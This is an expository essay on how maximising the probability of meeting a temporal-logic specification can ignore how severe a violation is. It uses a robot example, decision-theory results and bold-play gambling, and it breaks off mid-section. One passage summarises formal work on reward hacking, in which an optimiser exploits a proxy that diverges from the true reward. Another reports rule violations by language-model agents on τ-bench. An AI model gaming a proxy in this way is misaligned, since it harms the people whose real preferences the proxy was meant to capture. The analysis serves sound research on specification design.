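# Pass-or-fail safety properties and the severity of harm: when the probability of satisfying a temporal-logic specification misstates what stakeholders want

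## Temporal-logic properties, their probability, and expected utility

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for stating how a system should behave over time, such as that a robot never enters a stairwell or that every request eventually gets an answer. A formula divides the system's possible runs into those that satisfy it and those that violate it. When chance affects the system, engineers often compute the probability that a run satisfies the formula. Probabilistic model checking refers to automated methods for computing this probability from a mathematical model of the system.

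The first algorithms for probabilistic model checking date from the 1980s and were used mainly to prove randomised algorithms correct, as Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025) recount in *Probabilistic Model Checking*. Later users applied the methods to airbags, pacemakers, satellites and railway infrastructure. Technical standards for such systems are often based on safety integrity levels, which specify acceptable probabilities or rates of failure, and a model checker can compute whether a design stays within them. More recently, the emphasis has moved towards robots and autonomous systems, and from checking a finished design to generating a controller that meets a specification. As a result, probabilities once used to certify designs are now also used to select behaviour. Any number used to rank risky options functions as a utility function, and decision theory describes precisely what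 such a function implies about the preferences of the person who uses it.

### A robot with two routes

*Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) illustrates its subject with a robot crossing a six-cell grid containing a goal and a hazard. A similar but smaller hypothetical example makes the arithmetic easy. A robot delivers parcels on one floor of an office building and can be in five places: the start, a landing at the top of some stairs, a puddle, the stairwell, and the goal.

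- At the start it has two actions. *Direct* takes it to the goal with probability 0.9 and into the puddle with probability 0.1. *Detour* takes it to the landing with probability 0.6; with probability 0.4 a door sticks and it stays where it is.
- From the landing it reaches the goal with probability 0.95 and falls into the stairwell with probability 0.05.
- From the puddle it rolls on to the goal at the next step. At the goal, and in the stairwell, it stays for good.

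This is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and a probability distribution over next states for each state-action pair. The model also includes state labels. The goal is labeled "goal", and the puddle and the stairwell are both labeled "hazard".

A policy is a rule that chooses the system's action based on its current state or its whole history. Under a fixed policy, only chance affects what happens next, so the system behaves as a Markov chain, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present one. If the policy depends on the past, each state of the chain must be a whole history. A trace is the sequence of states in one complete run of the system. Traces are infinite by convention, so if a run stops, its last state repeats forever.

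### Requirements as formulas

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is the usual language for properties of single traces. It goes back as a specification language to Amir Pnueli in 1977, according to the survey by Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023), *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*. Its building blocks are statements that are true or false in a single state, such as "hazard". The familiar "not" (written ¬), "and" and "or" combine them, and a few operators add time:

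- G p, "always p": p holds in every state of the trace.
- F p, "eventually p": p holds in at least one state.
- p U q, "p until q": q holds at some point, and p holds in every state before that.

Four of the robot's traces show how the verdicts come apart.

| Trace | G ¬hazard | F goal | ¬hazard U goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| start, goal, goal, … | true | true | true |
| start, puddle, goal, goal, … | false | true | false |
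| start, landing, stairwell, stairwell, … | false | false | false |
| start, start, start, … | true | false | false |

Operators also nest. G F p means that p holds infinitely often, and G (request → F answer) means that an answer follows every request. *The P operator*, in the manual of the widely used model checker PRISM, gives a formula for an error that is never repaired, so the logic can express recovery. Very different requirements can also have the same form. For a self-driving car, Wongpiromsarn and colleagues write "no collision" and "obey the speed limit" as formulas that both begin with G, and the notation does not mark either breach as worse.

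### Safety properties and bad prefixes

Both driving rules are safety properties in the sense that Alpern and Schneider (1985) formalised in *Defining Liveness*. They treat a property as a set of traces, and call it a safety property if every trace outside the set has a finite opening stretch that no continuation can turn into a trace in the set. Such a stretch is a bad prefix, a notion that *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) takes from Kupferman and Vardi. The two states "start, puddle" form a bad prefix for G ¬hazard.

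The formula ¬hazard U goal is the intersection of a safety property, "no hazard before the goal", and a liveness property, "the goal, eventually". A liveness property is one that no finite stretch of behavior can rule out. A robot that waits at the start forever violates the formula, but the violation never becomes final, because the robot could still reach the goal later. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

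Informally, a safety property forbids some "bad thing". Alpern and Schneider require only that the bad thing be irremediable and happen at an identifiable point. Their examples include a deadlock and a queue that serves someone out of turn. "Irremediable" here means that nothing that happens later can make the trace satisfy the property. The robot that goes through the puddle and delivers its parcel can be wiped dry, but its trace still violates "never in a hazard".

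The same finality applies to monitors, which are programs that watch a system as it runs and output "true", "false" or "undecided". *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) proves that once a monitor outputs "true" or "false", no further observation changes that output. A monitor for G ¬hazard therefore outputs "false" when the robot enters the puddle and keeps that output whether the robot drives on or breaks down in the water.

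### The probability of a set of traces

A particular infinite trace often has probability zero, so the construction begins with sets of traces that share a finite opening stretch, called cylinder sets. Under a fixed policy, the probability of a cylinder set is the product of the transition probabilities along that stretch (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021, *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*). If the robot always takes the detour, the traces beginning "start, landing, goal" have probability 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57. Those in which the door sticks once have probability 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.228.

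These values extend in exactly one way to a probability measure on a much larger family of sets, the ones that complements and countable unions can build out of cylinder sets. Vardi showed in 1985 that the traces satisfying any given LTL formula belong to this family, a result on which *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) relies. So every LTL formula has a well-defined probability, which is its satisfaction probability under the given model and policy. For ¬hazard U goal under the always-detour policy it is

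0.57 + 0.228 + 0.0912 + … = 0.57 / (1 − 0.4) = 0.95.

The trace in which the wait never ends has probability zero, because the chance of the door sticking n times in a row is 0.4ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. The always-direct policy satisfies the specification with probability 0.9.

The satisfaction probability is only as accurate as the transition probabilities used to compute it. Badithela and colleagues study a car that must stop beside a pedestrian, and they derive the transition probabilities from a table of how often the car's vision system mistakes one kind of object for another. A different vision system gives a different satisfaction probability, even with the same controller and formula.

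### A bound to meet, or a score to maximise

Probabilistic computation tree logic, or PCTL, puts a bound on the satisfaction probability. The formula

P≥0.9 [ ¬hazard U goal ]

means that, from the present state, the robot reaches the goal without first entering a hazard with probability at least 0.9. There are two layers to this. The part in brackets is true or false of a trace. The whole formula is true or false of a state of the model, which is why Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2025), in *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems*, separate "path formulas" from "state formulas".

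When the model still contains choices, PRISM counts the formula as true only if every policy meets the bound. Every policy for this robot achieves at least 0.9, so the formula holds. If the bound were 0.93, the formula would fail because the direct route falls below it. An engineer who needs only one good policy can solve the synthesis problem, which is to find some policy that meets the bound, such as always taking the detour.

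The alternative is to drop the bound and use the satisfaction probability itself as a score. In PRISM's notation, the query Pmax=? [ ¬hazard U goal ] returns the highest probability that any policy attains, which is 0.95 for this robot, and a policy that attains it. Both routes satisfy a bound of 0.9, so the bound doesn't decide between them, but the score ranks the detour higher.

A deadline makes the contrast sharper. Suppose the robot must arrive within three steps, written in PCTL as ¬hazard U≤3 goal. Always taking the detour now succeeds with probability 0.57 + 0.228 = 0.798, which fails a bound of 0.8 by 0.002. The best policy tries the detour, tries it again if the door sticks, and goes direct on the last step if the door has stuck twice. It succeeds with probability 0.57 + 0.228 + 0.16 × 0.9 = 0.942, and the robot must count its steps to follow it.

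### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about when a person's choices under risk amount to maximising the average of some number. The objects of choice are lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. A policy is a lottery over traces, so the theorem applies to the robot directly. It assumes four things about the person's preferences among lotteries A, B and C:

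- **Completeness.** The person finds A at least as good as B, or B at least as good as A, or both (in which case they are indifferent).
- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Continuity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then some mixture of A and C, with A at probability p and C at 1 − p, is exactly as good as B.
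- **Independence.** Mixing both A and B with the same third lottery C, in the same proportion, leaves the ranking of A and B unchanged.

Anyone whose preferences obey all four axioms ranks lotteries by the expected value of a utility function on outcomes. The function is unique up to its scale and zero point. If u represents the preferences, so does au + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. We can therefore set the best outcome at 1 and the worst at 0, and the person's preferences then determine the utilities of the outcomes in between.

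Suppose only three outcomes matter to the building manager: a clean delivery (utility 1), a fall down the stairs (utility 0), and a delivery through the puddle (utility w). Continuity lets us find w, which is the probability of a clean delivery at which she would be indifferent between a certain splash and a gamble between a clean delivery and a fall. The direct route then has expected utility 0.9 + 0.1w and the detour has 0.95, so she should prefer the direct route whenever w is above 0.5. If she considers a splash trivial and sets w at 0.98, the direct route has expected utility 0.998, compared with 0.95 for the detour.

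### Whose preferences?

The satisfaction probability is an expected value. Kwiatkowska and colleagues define it that way in their 2021 review, assigning 1 to each trace that satisfies the formula and 0 to each trace that does not, then taking the average under the policy. Picking the policy with the highest satisfaction probability therefore maximises the expectation of this two-valued function, and a theorem on two-valued utilities states exactly when that agrees with maximising somebody's expected utility. In the robot example, the function sets w at 0. It describes a person who is indifferent between the robot certainly falling down the stairs and certainly getting its wheels wet, and who therefore sends it by the stairs. The manager is very unlikely to have those preferences. The values 0.95 and 0.9 are correct as probabilities, and the problem arises only from ranking the routes by them.

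The function discards severity, the amount of harm a violation does. The car that Badithela and colleagues describe must stop beside a pedestrian and must not stop in any earlier cell of the road. If the two rules are joined with "and", a car that halts a little early scores 0, the same as a car that drives past the pedestrian. Model checking does not require discarding severity. The logic in Kwiatkowska and colleagues' review can also bound expected costs, such as the expected number of times a robot enters a hazard within 20 steps. A cost of 1 for entering the stairwell and 0.02 for entering the puddle would rank the two routes as the manager does. But someone has to supply those figures, and the pass-or-fail formula cannot include them.

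The truth value of G ¬hazard also leaves out recoverability, the ability to return to satisfying a condition after violating it, usually within a stated time. The formula is false for both the robot in the puddle, which is clear of hazards one step later, and the robot in the stairwell, which never is. A designer could separate the two with F G ¬hazard, "eventually out of hazards for good", but a robot that sits in the puddle for a week before moving on also satisfies that formula.

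Finally, a pass-or-fail score omits how close a trace came to violating the specification, including for traces that satisfy it. A robot that passes a centimetre from the top stair scores 1, the same as one that stays two metres away. A model with states as coarse as "landing" and "stairwell" cannot represent the difference, but signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL for real-valued signals, can measure it as a distance.

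## When ranking by success probability matches expected utility: the goal-directed planner

Researchers in AI planning worked out when a pass-or-fail score and expected utility give the same ranking. The planners they studied take a starting state, a list of possible actions and a goal formula, and look for a sequence of actions that ends in a state where the formula holds. All plans that reach such a state count as equally good. In *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, Haddawy and Hanks (1998) reviewed the proceedings of three planning conferences from 1992 to 1996 and found 67 papers that reported an algorithm and defined success clearly enough to classify. Fifty-five of them used this all-or-nothing definition.

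If actions have uncertain effects, there may be no plan that guarantees the goal. The obvious alternative is to choose the plan most likely to reach it, which amounts to maximising a satisfaction probability. Haddawy and Hanks ask which utility functions would lead to the same choice. Their "plan" is a policy and their "chronicle" is a trace. Their simplest goals concern only the final state, whereas an LTL formula can concern the whole trace. The argument still applies, because it only requires that traces be divided into two sets.

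### Reading a goal as a preference

*Preferential Semantics for Goals* (Wellman and Doyle, 1991) starts with the most literal way to turn a goal into a preference. The only outcomes are "goal achieved" and "goal not achieved", and the agent prefers the first. Any function that gives the first a higher number represents this preference, so a goal amounts to a two-valued utility.

They find this reading inadequate, partly because neither success nor failure is a single outcome. Their example is the hungry monkey, a standard planning problem in which a monkey has to get some bananas. Successful runs differ in how long the monkey takes, how many bananas it gets and whether it slips on a peel, and many successes are worse than many failures. Even chess, where winning seems to be all that matters, fits only roughly, because games can end in draws and some games in a match matter more than others.

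Wellman and Doyle propose a weaker definition, in which a proposition is a goal if the agent likes any outcome in which it holds at least as much as an otherwise identical outcome in which it doesn't. By this definition, "never in a hazard" is a goal of the building manager in the office-robot example, because she would rather have any given run without a splash than with one. But the goal doesn't help her choose a route, because she also has to know how much worse a fall is than a splash. Wellman and Doyle accept that goals in their sense leave many decisions open until someone specifies how strongly the agent cares about each goal.

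### The theorem and its proof

Haddawy and Hanks credit the central result to a workshop paper they wrote in 1990. If, for any two policies, the one with the higher satisfaction probability also has the higher expected utility, then the utility function must assign one value to all satisfying traces and a lower value to all violating traces.

The converse is easy to check. If every satisfying trace has utility h and every violating trace has a lower utility l, a policy with satisfaction probability P has expected utility

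hP + l(1 − P) = l + (h − l)P,

which rises with P.

To prove the theorem itself, suppose that two violating traces differ in utility. Let the milder one have utility m and the worse one utility b, and let s be the utility of some satisfying trace. Now compare two policies:

- The *likelier* policy succeeds with probability p + ε, and when it fails it produces the worse failure.
- The *milder* policy succeeds with probability p, and when it fails it produces the milder failure.

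The expected utility of the likelier policy minus that of the milder one is

ε(s − b) − (1 − p)(m − b).

Here ε(s − b) is the expected utility gained from the extra chance of success, and (1 − p)(m − b) is the expected utility lost by failing badly instead of mildly. The loss does not depend on ε, so if p is below 1, a small enough ε makes the expression negative, and the policy that is more likely to succeed has the lower expected utility. This contradicts the assumption, so all violating traces must have the same utility.

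The office robot is an example of this construction, with the detour as the likelier policy, the direct route as the milder one, p = 0.9 and ε = 0.05. On the manager's scale (clean delivery 1, splash 0.98, fall 0), taking the detour instead of the direct route adds 0.05 to expected utility through the extra chance of success, but subtracts 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.098 through the worse kind of failure.

The same method works for satisfying traces. Suppose one successful run has utility g and a poorer one has utility f, and let v be the utility of some failure. A policy that succeeds with probability p + ε, always in the poorer way, differs in expected utility from one that succeeds with probability p, always in the better way, by

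ε(f − v) − p(g − f).

This is also negative for small ε if p is above 0. The ranking can therefore go wrong unless a delivery that scrapes every wall has the same utility as one that touches nothing. That leaves one value for success and one for failure, and success must have the higher value because a policy certain to succeed must rank above one certain to fail.

The theorem doesn't allow even small differences in utility among satisfying traces or among violating ones, but small differences can change the ranking only when two policies have similar chances of success. Suppose satisfying traces have utilities from 0.98 to 1 and violating traces from 0 to 0.02. A policy that succeeds with probability 0.9 then has an expected utility of at most 0.902, so any policy with a success probability above 0.921 is sure to beat it. According to Wellman and Doyle, Haddawy and Hanks used bounds of this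 general kind in 1990. Wellman and Doyle object that when an agent has several goals, variation in the other things it cares about can violate any fixed bound. The manager's utilities for failures range from 0 to 0.98, so the bounds don't help in her case.

### Frequency times severity

The proof can use any policies it likes. An engineer usually has a particular set to choose from, and for a restricted set a weaker condition is enough. Measure the harm of a violating trace as a loss of utility, and set the harm of every satisfying trace to zero. Then

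expected harm = P(violation) × conditional severity,

where conditional severity is the average harm of a policy's violating traces. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, score the safety of AI agents as 1 minus this product, and they correctly describe the decomposition as a mathematical identity.

A satisfaction probability contains only P(violation). It still ranks policies correctly if they all have the same conditional severity, because expected harm is then proportional to the probability of a violation. It also ranks them correctly if conditional severity never falls as P(violation) rises, since a policy that fails more often then fails at least as badly. Trouble comes from policies that fail rarely and badly. If policy B violates the specification less often than policy A, the two rankings disagree exactly when

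severity of B / severity of A > P(A violates) / P(B violates).

Here is an example with made-up numbers.

| | P(violation) | Harm per violation | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 1.5% | 1 | 0.015 |
| Policy B | 1% | 10 | 0.10 |

B ranks higher by satisfaction probability, at 99% to A's 98.5%. In 100,000 runs, B would have about 500 fewer violations than A but would cause about 10,000 units of harm, compared with A's 1,500. B's failures are ten times as bad as A's in this example, but A has the lower expected harm whenever they are more than 1.5 times as bad.

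Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters here. If engineers made both policies a thousand times safer, the threshold would still be 1.5, although less harm would be at stake. And the closer the two probabilities are, the smaller the difference in severity that reverses the ranking. At 1% and 1.1%, failures that are just over 10% worse are enough. (Expected harm is itself neutral about gambles over amounts of harm, which is a further choice that a decision-maker might not share.)

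A reversal of this kind appears in data from Rabanser and colleagues, who ran language-model agents on τ-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark. Another language model checked for broken rules, such as refunding the wrong amount or skipping an identity check, and graded their severity. The grades convert to weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. On the project's leaderboard, Princeton's *Safety on τ-bench (airline, original)*, the agent that broke rules least often ranks third for safety. Princeton's *Provider* page for Google identifies it as Gemini 3.0 Pro. It broke a rule in 5% of runs, compared with 6% for each of the two agents above it, but its average severity was 0.79, compared with 0.54 and 0.50. It ranks below them because its average severity was about 1.5 times that of even the harsher of the two, while they broke rules only 1.2 times as often.

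This is an illustration more than a finding about the models. Rabanser and colleagues ran each of the 50 tasks in the original airline set five times, so one percentage point is two or three runs. Nearly half the tasks contain errors. The researchers removed those tasks for Princeton's *Safety on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which still has one close reversal in the middle of the table, where an agent with violations in 14% of runs and an average severity of 0.50 ranks just above one with 12% and 0.60.

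Ranking by success probability often gives the same order as ranking by expected harm. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* implies a violation rate of 5.1% and an average severity of 0.625, while Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* implies 6.4% and 0.600. GPT-5.5's violations were slightly milder on average, but GPT-5.2 has both the lower violation rate and the lower expected harm (0.032 compared with 0.038).

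The score is also limited by its weights, which run from 0.25 to 1. One agent's average severity can therefore be at most four times another's, and an agent that breaks rules more than four times as often as another will always rank lower. This range is too narrow for policies A and B, whose severities differ by a factor of ten. The identity is exact for any weights, so it can't be used to choose them.

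### What happens when policies can be mixed

The two rankings agree as long as, whenever one policy has a higher probability of violation than another, it also has higher expected harm. Agreement is much harder to achieve if the engineer can also randomise between policies.

Now suppose the engineer may toss a weighted coin before the run and follow whichever policy it selects. Each coordinate of the mixture is a weighted average of the policies' coordinates, so mixing two policies fills in the line segment between their points, and mixing three whose points are not on one line fills in a triangle. For any policy inside the triangle, there is another slightly to the right and below that violates the specification more often but does less harm. The rankings therefore agree only if all the points lie on a single rising line. If one of the policies never violates the specification, that line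 passes through the origin, and all the policies that do violate it have the same conditional severity.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, prove a general result of this type for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a policy by maximising a numerical reward. They compare a "true" reward with a proxy for it, and call the pair hackable if some change of policy raises the expected value of the proxy and lowers that of the true reward. Over the set of all policies, a pair is unhackable only if one of the rewards has the same expected value under every policy or both rank the policies identically. The same result holds for the set of policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy.

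Skalse and colleagues argue that for any true reward and any finite set containing at least two policies that behave differently, some proxy ranks the policies differently from the true reward without ever contradicting it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition by requiring that the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy is expected to take each action in each state, do not all lie on one line. Two policies are too few because two points always lie on a line. If both rewards distinguish between the two policies, the proxy either agrees with the true reward completely or reverses it.

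The same paper uses a cleaning robot to show when a crude proxy is good enough. The robot chooses which of three rooms to clean, and its proxy reward is the number of rooms cleaned. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, any two are worth more than any one, so ranking by count never contradicts ranking by true value. If the third room is worth 3 instead, cleaning it alone is better than cleaning the other two, but the proxy ranks it lower. Counting violations without weighing their severity has the same weakness and is harmless under similar conditions.

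Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is arguably too strict. One misranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if the search for a good policy would never come near either policy in the pair. The same caution applies to Haddawy and Hanks's theorem, which shows that a reversal is possible for any utility that is not two-valued. Whether one occurs depends on the probabilities and severities of the available policies.

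### Why planners kept goals

One response would be to replace goals with a utility function over traces. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999) describe decision-theoretic planning in roughly these terms, as a search for courses of action with high expected utility instead of plans guaranteed to achieve certain goals. Haddawy and Hanks wanted some of this generality but had practical reasons to keep goals.

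People can communicate a goal more easily than a utility function. A goal also helps the planner search. If the goal is to have a truck loaded, the planner can look for actions that result in a loaded truck, then for actions that make those possible, and so work backwards to the present. The planner can also use the goal to determine which facts are relevant and how far ahead to look. A utility function that only returns a number for a finished plan offers no such guidance, so the planner has to build complete plans, work out their possible outcomes, compare them and try again, with no indication of how to improve them. Wellman and Doyle make a similar case for goals as a useful approximation, and add that a goal gives the planner a simple test for when to stop.

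Haddawy and Hanks objected to the two-valued utility of simple goals, and also complained that such goals concern only the end of a plan. This rules out deadlines, conditions to maintain, and goals such as making one thing true without letting another become true in the meantime. Temporal logic can express all of these, and the last has the same form as the office robot's specification, ¬hazard U goal. But a temporal formula still assigns no value to partial success or to saving fuel.

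### Grading the goal

Their solution is to keep the goal formula and attach a graded utility to it. In the simplest version, the utility of a trace is a weighted sum,

U = k₁U₁ + … + kₙUₙ + kᵣUᵣ,

where each of U₁ to Uₙ measures how well the trace satisfies one goal, Uᵣ covers resources such as fuel, and the weights express how much of one the decision-maker would give up for another. A sum is only appropriate if preferences about each component do not depend on the others. "Have the truck fuelled and loaded by 7 a.m." fails this test, because a loaded truck with no fuel is worth little. Haddawy and Hanks treat it as a single goal with two interacting parts.

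For a goal with a deadline, they add up what the plan achieves at each time, with a weight that can fall as the delay grows. Their example is a delivery of four tons of tomatoes, due in 240 minutes and worth nothing after 280. The weight falls in a straight line over the last forty minutes, and the value of a delivery is proportional to its size. Consider two plans that each deliver only two tons:

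- One has a 50% chance of delivering both tons at the deadline, and a 50% chance of delivering one at the deadline and one a minute later.
- The other has a 40% chance of delivering both tons at the deadline, and a 60% chance of delivering both a minute later.

Their expected utilities are 39.75/41 and 39.4/41, so the plan with less delay scores slightly higher. A planner with the goal "four tons by the deadline" would give both plans a success probability of zero, so it would rank them equally.

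Goals without natural quantities can also be partly satisfied. If the goal is to have block B on top of a red block by noon, B on a block of another colour might be worth 0.7 of full success. For a condition that should hold throughout a period, such as keeping a room between 65 and 75 degrees from 9 to 5, Haddawy and Hanks divide the period into stretches of constant temperature. They score each stretch by its temperature and length, and the sum of the scores is the utility of the trace. This utility can distinguish a room that reaches 76 degrees for a minute from one that stays at 90 all afternoon, which a formula beginning with G cannot.

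Haddawy and Hanks get these numbers by asking the decision-maker about gambles, the same method that gave the manager's utility for a splash. For example, they ask what guaranteed delivery would be as good as an even chance of four tons or nothing. Someone who answers "two tons" is risk-neutral over that range. They concede that whether their independence assumptions are reasonable is subjective and depends on the person and the problem.

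The computation was manageable in their examples. *Utility-Directed Planning*, which uses a similar model, also claims that optimal planning can be tractable for utilities much richer than simple goals. In a version of the tomato problem with two trucks and a choice of roads, a planner called DRIPS found the best of 41 possible plans after computing the expected utility of 12. On a medical problem with over 6,000 plans, it ruled out 89% without evaluating them individually. Another planner, PYRRHUS, assumes that the effects of actions are certain. When the deadline was too early for any plan to meet, finding the best plan under a graded utility was easier for PYRRHUS than searching for one that reached the goal. When the deadline was late enough for any minimal workable plan to meet it, the graded problem was harder.

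A planner with a graded utility can sometimes go back to comparing probabilities, and Haddawy and Hanks derive a threshold for doing so. Suppose a stack of blocks is to stand for ten hours that all count equally, with B on C earning half the utility and A on B on C earning all of it. One unfinished plan has probability α of putting B on C from the first hour onwards. Another has a 90% chance of leaving B off C for the first nine hours. The first plan's expected utility is at least 0.5α, however the planner completes it. The second plan's is at most 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19, which assumes full success in the last hour and, in the remaining 10% of cases, full success throughout. So if α is above 0.38, the planner can discard the second plan without finishing either.

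## The risk attitudes of a pass-or-fail threshold on harm

If an outcome can only be a pass or a fail, nobody can have an attitude to risk about it. Economists call a person risk-averse if she would rather have a gamble's average outcome for certain than take the gamble. "Satisfied" and "violated" have no average, so she can't make that comparison. Everyone who prefers satisfaction to violation ranks gambles by the probability of "satisfied".

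Attitudes to risk appear once the verdict depends on a quantity. Let x be the harm a run does, say in thousands of dollars of damage, and let the run satisfy the property when x is at most a limit t. The two-valued utility is then

u(x) = 1 if x ≤ t, and u(x) = 0 if x > t.

If a policy causes random harm X, the policy's expected utility is P(X ≤ t), the satisfaction probability. Since harms have averages, we can ask which gambles someone with this utility would accept.

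Decision theorists call this step-shaped function an aspiration utility. Abbas and Matheson, in *Utility - Probability Duality*, trace the idea to Herbert Simon, who suggested in 1955 that people simplify decisions by sorting outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory. Simon also expected the dividing line to move as a person's circumstances changed, whereas a limit in a specification is normally fixed.

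### A limit of 10

Suppose the limit is $10,000 of damage. A run that does $11,000 of damage and a run that does $1 million both have utility 0, so anyone who uses this utility function is indifferent between them. (Value-at-risk, the loss that a bank expects to exceed with only some small probability, likewise stays the same if the losses beyond it grow.) A run that does no damage and a run that does $10,000 also have equal utility.

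A certain harm of 11, which is over the limit, has an expected utility of 0. A gamble with a 5% chance of 0 harm and a 95% chance of 1,000 has an expected utility of 0.05, so it ranks higher, although its average harm is 950. It would still rank higher if the chance of 0 harm were one in a million and the other outcome were a harm of a billion. When the sure outcome is over the limit, any gamble with some chance of staying within the limit ranks higher, however much harm it risks.

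The attitude reverses when a sure outcome within the limit is available. A certain harm of 10 has expected utility 1. A gamble with a 99% chance of no harm and a 1% chance of a harm of 11 has expected utility 0.99, so it ranks lower, although its average harm is only 0.11. Any option with some chance of exceeding the limit ranks below the sure outcome, however low its average harm.

Tightening the limit does not help with catastrophes, because it only makes the recklessness begin at a lower level of harm. With a limit of 1, the same gamble on a harm of 1,000 ranks above a certain harm of 2.

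Many people show a milder version of this pattern. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in prospect theory that people tend to be cautious about gains and take risks to avoid losses, both measured from a reference point. Abbas and Matheson quote Kahneman and Tversky's remark that a person who has not made peace with his losses may accept gambles he would otherwise refuse. The step function is an extreme case, with t as the reference point.

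### Bold play in an unfavourable casino

Some people do face a threshold. In their 1965 book *How to Gamble If You Must*, the mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage imagined a gambler whose creditors will kill him unless he repays a debt in full. Suppose a gambler has a quarter of the money she owes and can get more only by making even-money bets at a casino, each of which she wins with probability 0.4. She plays until she has the full sum or nothing. Siegrist's exposition, which has the same title as the book, compares two strategies.

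In bold play, she stakes everything she has or the amount she still needs, whichever is smaller. If she starts with a quarter of the target, she stakes all of it. If she wins, she has half the target and stakes all of that. She reaches the target only if she wins both bets, which has probability 0.4² = 0.16.

In timid play, she stakes the same small amount every time. If she starts with x stakes and needs a, and wins each bet with probability p and loses with probability q, her probability of success is

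((q/p)ˣ − 1) / ((q/p)ᵃ − 1).

With stakes of one hundredth of the target, x is 25, a is 100 and q/p is 1.5, so the probability of reaching the target is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴. Larger fixed stakes give a higher probability, but none of those below does as well as bold play.

| Stake, as a share of the target | Probability of reaching the target |
|---|---|
| 1/100 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 1/20 | 0.002 |
| 1/4 | 0.123 |
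| Bold play | 0.16 |

The reason is that the casino takes its cut from every bet. On average she loses 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 of whatever she stakes. She finishes with the whole target or nothing, so her probability of success equals her average final fortune as a share of the target. If S is the average total she stakes over the whole game, again as a share of the target, then

P(success) = 0.25 − 0.2 × S.

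Under bold play, S is 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the formula gives 0.16. With the smallest stakes, she plays about 125 games on average, so S is about 1.25 and the casino's cut takes the entire quarter.

Dubins and Savage proved that no strategy beats bold play when the chance of winning each bet is below one half. One can prove this by showing that making any other bet first, and then playing boldly, never raises the probability of success. Schweinsberg (2018) starts from Dubins and Savage's theorem in *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*. Siegrist shows that infinitely many other strategies do as well as bold play.

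With bold play, the gambler loses 36% of her money on average, since her expected final wealth is 0.16, or 64% of the 0.25 she started with. She could keep all of it by not playing, but then she would certainly miss the target. The gamble is sensible for a debtor who will die if she misses the target. It makes much less sense for somebody who would be almost as happy with 99% of the target as with all of it, and who chose a round number because the specification required one. A controller that maximises satisfaction probability is in the gambler's position whenever its most likely result is a small breach of the limit. It will take any available gamble that might avoid the breach, however bad the result if the gamble fails.

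The same utility can also produce great caution. If the gambler wins each bet with probability 0.6 instead of 0.4, staking one hundredth of the target each time gets her there with probability 0.99996, while bold play succeeds with probability 0.36. Schweinsberg also proves that if the casino caps each stake at an irrational fraction of the target, always staking as much as is allowed and useful is no longer optimal, even at unfavourable odds. So a designer can't tell from the threshold alone whether an optimiser will play boldly or timidly.

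### Investors who get everything or nothing

Financial economists have studied investors who want the best chance of reaching a target sum b by a given date. Browne showed in 1999 that when the bank's interest rate is too low to reach b safely, the best investment pays exactly b if the stock market finishes above a certain level and nothing otherwise. *Optimal Payoffs under State-dependent Preferences* (Bernard, Moraux and colleagues, 2018) gives a short proof of this result.

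In their example, an investor has 100 and wants 106 in a year. The bank pays 2%, and the stock has an expected growth rate of 6% and a volatility of 30%. Their formulas imply that the best plan has about a 97.2% chance of paying 106 and about a 2.8% chance of losing everything, which happens if the stock falls by more than about 43%. Leaving the money in the bank would guarantee 102, which counts as failure because it is below 106.

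The failures are total because a payment below 106 adds nothing to the probability of success, and neither does money above 106. The investor therefore buys a payoff of exactly 106 in as many market conditions as she can afford, and saves money by taking nothing in the rest. The rest includes crashes, because a promise to pay out in a crash is the most expensive kind to buy.

Maximising a satisfaction probability does more than ignore severity, because it means making failures worse whenever that makes them even slightly rarer. A maximiser will therefore seek out plans like the earlier policy B, which failed rarely but badly. Bernard and colleagues suspect that investors may not like such a plan, because its result depends entirely on the market's level on the last day.

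Abbas and Matheson see the same problem in companies. An executive who sets a manager a fixed target is in effect asking the manager to act on a step utility, and the manager's choices then often fail to maximise the executive's own expected utility. They propose adjusting the target for each gamble so that the probability of exceeding it equals the executive's expected utility. In their example, the payoff lies between $0 and $200, most likely near $100, and a risk-averse executive's expected utility is about 0.9. The target should therefore be about $45, which the payoff exceeds about 90% of the time. With targets set this way, the gamble most likely to meet its target is also the one the executive would choose. But every gamble has a different target, and the executive needs a graded utility to calculate them.

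### Making the limit uncertain

A good reply to all this keeps the pass-or-fail test but makes the limit random. The bold gambler is an example. Before her last bet, her fortune has a graded value to her, because her chance of success is 0.16 with a quarter of the target, 0.4 with half and 0.64 with three quarters. Siegrist shows that these chances are values of the distribution function of a random number W between 0 and 1. In binary, W has a 0 for each win and a 1 for each loss, in the order the games are played, and the gambler reaches the target exactly when W is below her starting fortune as a fraction of the target. One quarter is 0.01 in binary, so W is below it only if she wins the first two games.

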